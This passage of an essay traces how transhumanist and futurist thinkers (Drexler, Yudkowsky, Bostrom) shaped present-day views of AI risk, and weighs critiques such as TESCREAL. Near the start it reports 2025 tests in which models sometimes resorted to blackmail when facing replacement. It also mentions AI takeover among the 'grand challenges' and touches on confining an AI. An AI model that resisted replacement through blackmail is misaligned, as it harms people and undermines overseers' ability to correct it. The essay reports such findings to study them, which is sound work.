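Drexler has continued the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" (2025), he argues that people expect an intelligent machine to try to survive and gain power because the only intelligent beings they have known are products of evolution. Every ancestor of an animal had to survive long enough to reproduce. Developers select AI systems for doing tasks well, which a system can do without caring whether it continues to exist. He allows that a system trained on human writing may pick up human patterns of behaviour, including bad ones, but he treats this as an engineering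 fault rather than the nature of intelligence.

Drexler's essays of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of these systems could propose plans and others look for flaws in them, while people make the choices. He expects AI to increase enormously how much societies can design and build, including defences. He argues that if there is enough for everybody to become very rich, rivals have less to gain from fighting and more to lose. *Engines of Creation* similarly called for building defensive shields first and inviting the Soviet Union to take part, but he no longer relies on one leading force to provide security.

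One objection to Drexler's view is that customers want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that only give advice would lose to systems that act, because a person who must approve each step slows everything down. Companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. Drexler can reply that an agent with a definite task and a time limit is still a service, and most current agents fit that description. It fits less well as tasks grow from fixing a bug to running a company, which has no definite end.

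Experiments also cast doubt on the claim that AI systems do not want anything. In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement in a fictional office. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been imitating stories about people or machines, but imitated self-preservation can do the same harm as the real thing if the system acts on it. Drexler's strongest point still stands, because he argued that people could get the benefits of AI without building agents, not that agents were impossible. It is unclear whether competing companies and governments will accept this slower, more careful arrangement. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that they would not.

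### One challenge among many

Some recent writers on AI no longer treat nanotechnology as a special case. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. At ten times the normal pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to about eight months.

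"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists "grand challenges" that a period of rapid, AI-driven technological progress could bring, including AI takeover, new ways for a small group to seize power, the treatment of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. It includes atomically precise manufacturing, its term for what Drexler proposed, among the new destructive technologies, alongside biological weapons and drone swarms.

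MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether people could leave these problems for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve, which was the hope behind the old argument for building AI before nanotechnology. They think this would work for some of the problems. But they argue that others will arrive before superintelligence, and that some require decisions early, before anyone is powerful enough to refuse an agreement.

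Unlike the earlier argument, their approach does not depend on predicting when nanotechnology will arrive, but it does assume that AI speeds up most kinds of research. If chemists still had to wait months for each result, AI might bring a century of progress in software and mathematics within a few years but much less in molecular machines.

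## How much of today's thinking about AI comes from this tradition?

Several critics argue that AI companies, and many of the researchers who warn about their products, got their picture of the future from the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s. Some of this influence is easy to document, such as the email lists and conferences where future founders met, but other parts of the argument depend on similarities that may be coincidence.

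### What counts as evidence

Evidence that one thinker influenced another comes in four main kinds. The later writer may cite the earlier work, or say where an idea came from. The two may have shared an employer, a funder or a meeting place. Or their ideas may only resemble each other, which is the weakest evidence because people working on the same problem often reach the same answer.

A citation shows that a writer knew the earlier work, but the writer may have had the idea before reading it. Drexler, for example, cited Feynman but said he already had the idea.

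People's own testimony is usually better evidence of influence, especially if they gave it soon after the event. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted AI companies to stop, but he was in a position to know.

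Shared institutions show only that influence could have happened. According to McCray, NASA's Ames Research Center in California hosted O'Neill's study of space colonies, later some of the computer modelling of molecular machines, and from 2009 Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded with money from Google. But Ames is a large laboratory close to Silicon Valley, so its links to all three are weak evidence of influence. An interview with Drexler provides a closer link. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money), consulted him for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, and he told its staff that his scientific critics had misunderstood him. The interview shows interest in his ideas, though not agreement with them.

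A similar idea and a shared workplace are each weak evidence of influence, though together they can look strong. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a new reason for his alarm about AI: thousands of copies of one network can each learn something different and share it at once. Moravec had imagined copied minds merging their memories in 1988, and both men were at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s. But Hinton has explained that he reached the idea while trying to design computers that use less power, and anyone who trains many copies of a network could notice the same thing.

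By these standards, some familiar claims hold up much better than others:

| Claim | Best evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of nanotechnology made Yudkowsky hurry to build AI | His own messages and plan, 1999 and 2000 | Very well |
| Bostrom drew on Drexler for the idea of speeding up protective technologies | Citation in his 2002 paper | Well, though the general rule seems to be his own |
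| OpenAI began partly because of Yudkowsky | Altman's testimony | Fairly well |
| DeepMind came out of this tradition | Legg's testimony about Kurzweil, and Thiel's money | Well for its goal and early funding, badly for its methods |
| Fast takeoff comes from the assembler breakthrough | Yudkowsky's reliance on Drexler in 1998 | Only in part |
| A "decisive strategic advantage" is Drexler's leading force under another name | Resemblance, and Bostrom's knowledge of Drexler's book | Possible |
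| Confining an AI comes from Drexler's sealed laboratories | Resemblance | Badly, since computer scientists were already confining programs |

Good published the idea of a fast AI takeoff twenty-one years before Drexler's book, and when Vinge bet on a "hard takeoff" in 1998, he was thinking of large numbers of linked processors. This weakens the claim that the idea came from nanotechnology, though the claim is plausible because both accounts describe slow progress until the first assembler or self-improving machine, followed by a jump.

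Drexler's work on molecular nanotechnology gave a reason to expect rapid change once a takeoff had begun. Yudkowsky relied on it for this argument in 1998, and he appealed to molecular machines again in his 2008 debate with Hanson.

### McCray's visioneers

McCray called people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", a blend of visionary and engineer, because they not only made predictions but also worked out designs, raised money and campaigned. Most of them worked outside the universities and agencies that pay for ordinary research. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped launch the Foresight Institute, told McCray that a typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand.

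McCray uses a concept from medieval history, the "textual community", to explain how the ideas spread. The term describes a group that gathers around authoritative books and the people who interpret them. Space enthusiasts, cryonicists and nanotechnologists read many of the same books, and some moved from one cause to another. Yudkowsky's list of three books to read in the correct order fits this description well.

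McCray's is the best-documented of the general accounts. He interviewed Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Hanson and Brand, among others, and read Brand's private papers. But his subject is space, nanotechnology and longer life, and he mentions AI mostly in passing. He reports that in spring 1988 Drexler taught a Stanford course sponsored by Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, but he does not trace any later work on AI to it.

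McCray thinks thousands of scientists would be doing nanotechnology today without Drexler, but they might call it something else or the field might be more scattered. Similarly, researchers would have built neural networks without *Engines of Creation* or *Mind Children*, since that work began in the 1940s and continued separately. It is much less certain that anyone would have funded a company like DeepMind in 2010 without those books.

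### Technology as salvation

Other critics think the futurists were offering a religion. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in the San Francisco Bay Area, made the case in a 2007 blog post, *A Superlative Schema* (2007). He matched three attributes of God with three promises of the futurists:

| Attribute of God | Futurist version | What Carrico would put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | Superintelligence | Ordinary well-founded knowledge |
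| Can do anything | Greatly enhanced powers, above all very long life | Health care that people freely choose |
| Is perfectly good | Superabundance | Shared wealth and public investment |

Carrico wrote that theologians never managed to reconcile the three divine attributes, since a being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. He thought the futurist versions came from a fear of death and chance, and that their appeal made politics look unnecessary.

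Carrico argues from resemblance, and the third row is a loose fit, because having plenty of everything is not the same as being good. His remark about fear of death applies to some of these people, including Moravec, but it fits Good badly, since Good arrived at his argument by thinking about machine design. One reader objected that Carrico's label "Robot Cult" should not cover everyone who thinks strong AI is possible this century and very important.

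The science writer Adam Becker extends this criticism to the people now running technology companies. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) calls their outlook an "ideology of technological salvation". In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he described it as close to a religious faith and said it convinces billionaires that what is good for their businesses is good for humanity. He cited Altman's suggestion that people could build a superintelligence and ask it how to fix the climate. Becker answered that fixing the climate is mainly a matter of political persuasion, and that a superintelligence could do it only by taking over the world.

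Becker also argued that growth has to end. Energy use that rises by 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. Starting from today's roughly 20 trillion watts, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 300 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 1,000. Becker gave similar figures and said that many of these people miss the point, but Drexler made the same argument in *Engines of Creation*. Becker's criticism may well be fair to some of today's executives, but it doesn't describe the whole tradition well.

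The political scientist Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, draws on Becker's book to trace the influence of Vinge's ideas through Kurzweil and Yudkowsky to the AI companies and then to Washington. From private conversations, he concluded that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States stopped selling China the most advanced chips. Readers can't check these conversations, and officials also had ordinary military reasons for the policy. The plan to stay a couple of years ahead until AI takes off resembles Drexler's leading force, but governments have long wanted to stay ahead of their rivals.

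Farrell also suggests that a quest for eternal life may have persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative. If so, a false belief helped to produce a technology that works. Farrell compares this to the effect described by the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped to start modern capitalism.

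### Jones's memory of 2005

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubted that Drexler's hard machines could work, was invited to a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco in 2005. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of Becker's book, he recalls meeting Drexler, Merkle, Hall and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing. They treated him kindly, but he felt uncomfortable among so many people whose beliefs he didn't share. Most of them expected Drexler's nanotechnology to arrive soon and bring abundance, an end to disease and old age, and machines that would merge with people or overtake them.

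The audience included bloggers, dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence industry and the odd congressman. Twenty years later, Jones writes, the millionaires have hundreds of billions of dollars, and the politician closest to them is the Vice-President. Jones was a guest with no reason to flatter anyone, so he is a good witness to what the meeting was like. But his recollection doesn't show that the people there became the powerful people of 2025, or that today's billionaires learned their ideas from them.

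Jones is fairer to Drexler than most critics are. He sees almost no progress towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology, and points out that softer, more biological methods helped deliver a Covid vaccine. He thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, and calls him "interestingly wrong". But he rejects the complaint that hostile scientists stopped the work. He argues that if a billion dollars a year for ten years would have been enough, somebody in Europe or East Asia would have spent it.

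His review names the same three hopes that Carrico listed in 2007. He may have taken them from Carrico, but the futurists promised all three openly, so the match is not evidence that he did.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious claim. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven outlooks:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism.
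- Singularitarianism, the belief that a superintelligence is coming and will transform everything.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that Ben Goertzel promotes, which hopes to spread through space and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism, meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously.

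In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the aim of building AGI back to eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by their institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of why so many companies are trying to build AGI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children. In the second, from the 1970s, genetic engineering and later the prospect of nanotechnology made it seem possible to change people directly, and transhumanists wanted to go beyond the human species.

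Torres's main example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru adds that Thiel and Musk invested in DeepMind, and that Sam Bankman-Fried, who set out to get rich in order to give the money away, put about half a billion dollars into Anthropic. She says she and Torres coined a single acronym for these movements because their members overlap and go to the same conferences.

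This evidence shows a real network, which Torres knew from the inside as a former longtermist. The funding evidence is out of date, however, because Amazon and Google later invested far more in Anthropic than Bankman-Fried did.

The link with eugenics is much stronger for some writers in this tradition than for others. Julian Huxley, who used the word *transhumanism* in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses embryo selection as one way to raise human intelligence. But Moravec rejected genetic improvement, Drexler wanted to repair the people who already existed, and Good was writing about machines.

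In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres goes further and says that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside this framework. That is too strong, since a company can build AI to sell it, and a government can want AI because its rivals have it. The claim is most convincing for the years around 2010, when hardly anyone without a special belief in AGI would have invested in it. Globaia is more careful in its digest of the paper, noting that many people who work on AI don't know about these outlooks, and that people linked to one of them need not hold all the views described.

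Critics still use the argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Gebru and Torres in arguing that AI safety research neglects anti-Black racism. It also criticizes AI companies for writing their own safety rules without consulting the public, an objection that doesn't depend on Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society.

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was one of the original cosmists, who hoped that people would perfect themselves and spread through the universe. His equation for a rocket's final speed holds whether or not his philosophy was sound. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that transhumanists claim the Enlightenment as their ancestor, but a respectable origin doesn't make their ideas right either.

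Origins do matter when people have to rely on other people's judgement. Suppose a hundred experts estimate the same thing, and their errors are correlated because they read the same books and share the same friends. If the correlation is *r*, the average of *n* such estimates is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. This is the best use of Gebru and Torres's evidence. It doesn't show that the warnings about AI are wrong, but it is a good reason to count a hundred members of one community as far fewer than a hundred witnesses.

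People feared that machines might take control before *Engines of Creation* was published, so the futurists cannot have invented the worry. *TASRA* (2023), a study of AI's risks to society, lists Samuel Butler in 1863, the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920, Turing in 1951, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, which is roughly what researchers now call the alignment problem. Most of today's researchers may still have heard the worry from the futurists.

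Many of those who now warn about AI also came from outside the futurist circle. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, in a public warning, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began warning of them at about the same time. Truthdig quotes Gebru herself saying that neither man had belonged to the bundle.

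But the newcomers were not entirely independent. Torres remembers people in the longtermist community discussing, years earlier, how to convince Hinton and Bengio, and Gebru says that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Tegmark. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who says Yudkowsky's writing drew him into the subject, helped start both Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre on extinction risks. Bengio has mostly attributed his change of mind to the abilities of ChatGPT. The newcomers are probably partly independent witnesses, and better ones than the futurists on how neural networks behave.

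Another reply is that the acronym lumps too much together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as more uniform than it is. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the people in the bundle share some premises, such as that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who want different things even though a medieval peasant would notice how much they have in common. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

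Brennan also argues that the quarrel is mainly about facts. Torres objects that longtermists neglect people alive today for the sake of perhaps 10⁵⁸ future people. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone would mean about 80 million expected deaths among the living, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, so anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to worry even without counting future people. Longtermism changes the conclusion only when the probability is tiny, and Brennan says that philosophers in the movement usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes they would like to solve.

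*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests keeping what is useful on both sides by separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Similarly, people may agree that justice matters while disagreeing about what is just. The futurists supplied one conception of AI safety, in which AGI is the turning point of history. Someone can reject that conception and still want AI systems to be safe.

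### Four old friends in January 2026

The Extropians are the clearest evidence that a shared background does not decide the question. On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all regulars of the old email list, met online to discuss AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly pro-AI, describes the event.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands how today's AI models work inside, so a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a treaty and to be willing to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war.

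More emphasised the danger of not building AGI, because everyone alive will die of ageing unless somebody finds a cure. Opponents of Yudkowsky's position preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines. That sounds like Drexler's active shield, and the resemblance is some evidence of his influence, since these people had discussed his ideas for decades. Vita-More said they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but added that "we're not aligned".

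The "doomers" and transhumanists whom Mindplex presents as opposing sides agree on more than that framing suggests. Yudkowsky still hopes for what Farrell quotes as a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right. He and More differ about the risk, and a rough calculation shows how small a reduction in risk could justify delaying AGI. About 40 million people, or half a per cent of everyone alive, die each year of causes linked to ageing. If AGI ended ageing as soon as it arrived, and only people living now counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

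Someone who puts the total risk at 1 per cent could therefore justify a delay of at most two years, even if waiting removed the risk completely. Someone who puts it at 95 per cent and thinks waiting could halve it could justify several decades. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because they would lose very little from a delay compared with losing everything to extinction.

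Members of the group don't agree on who first thought of the paperclip maximiser, the example that Bostrom made famous. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented it himself.
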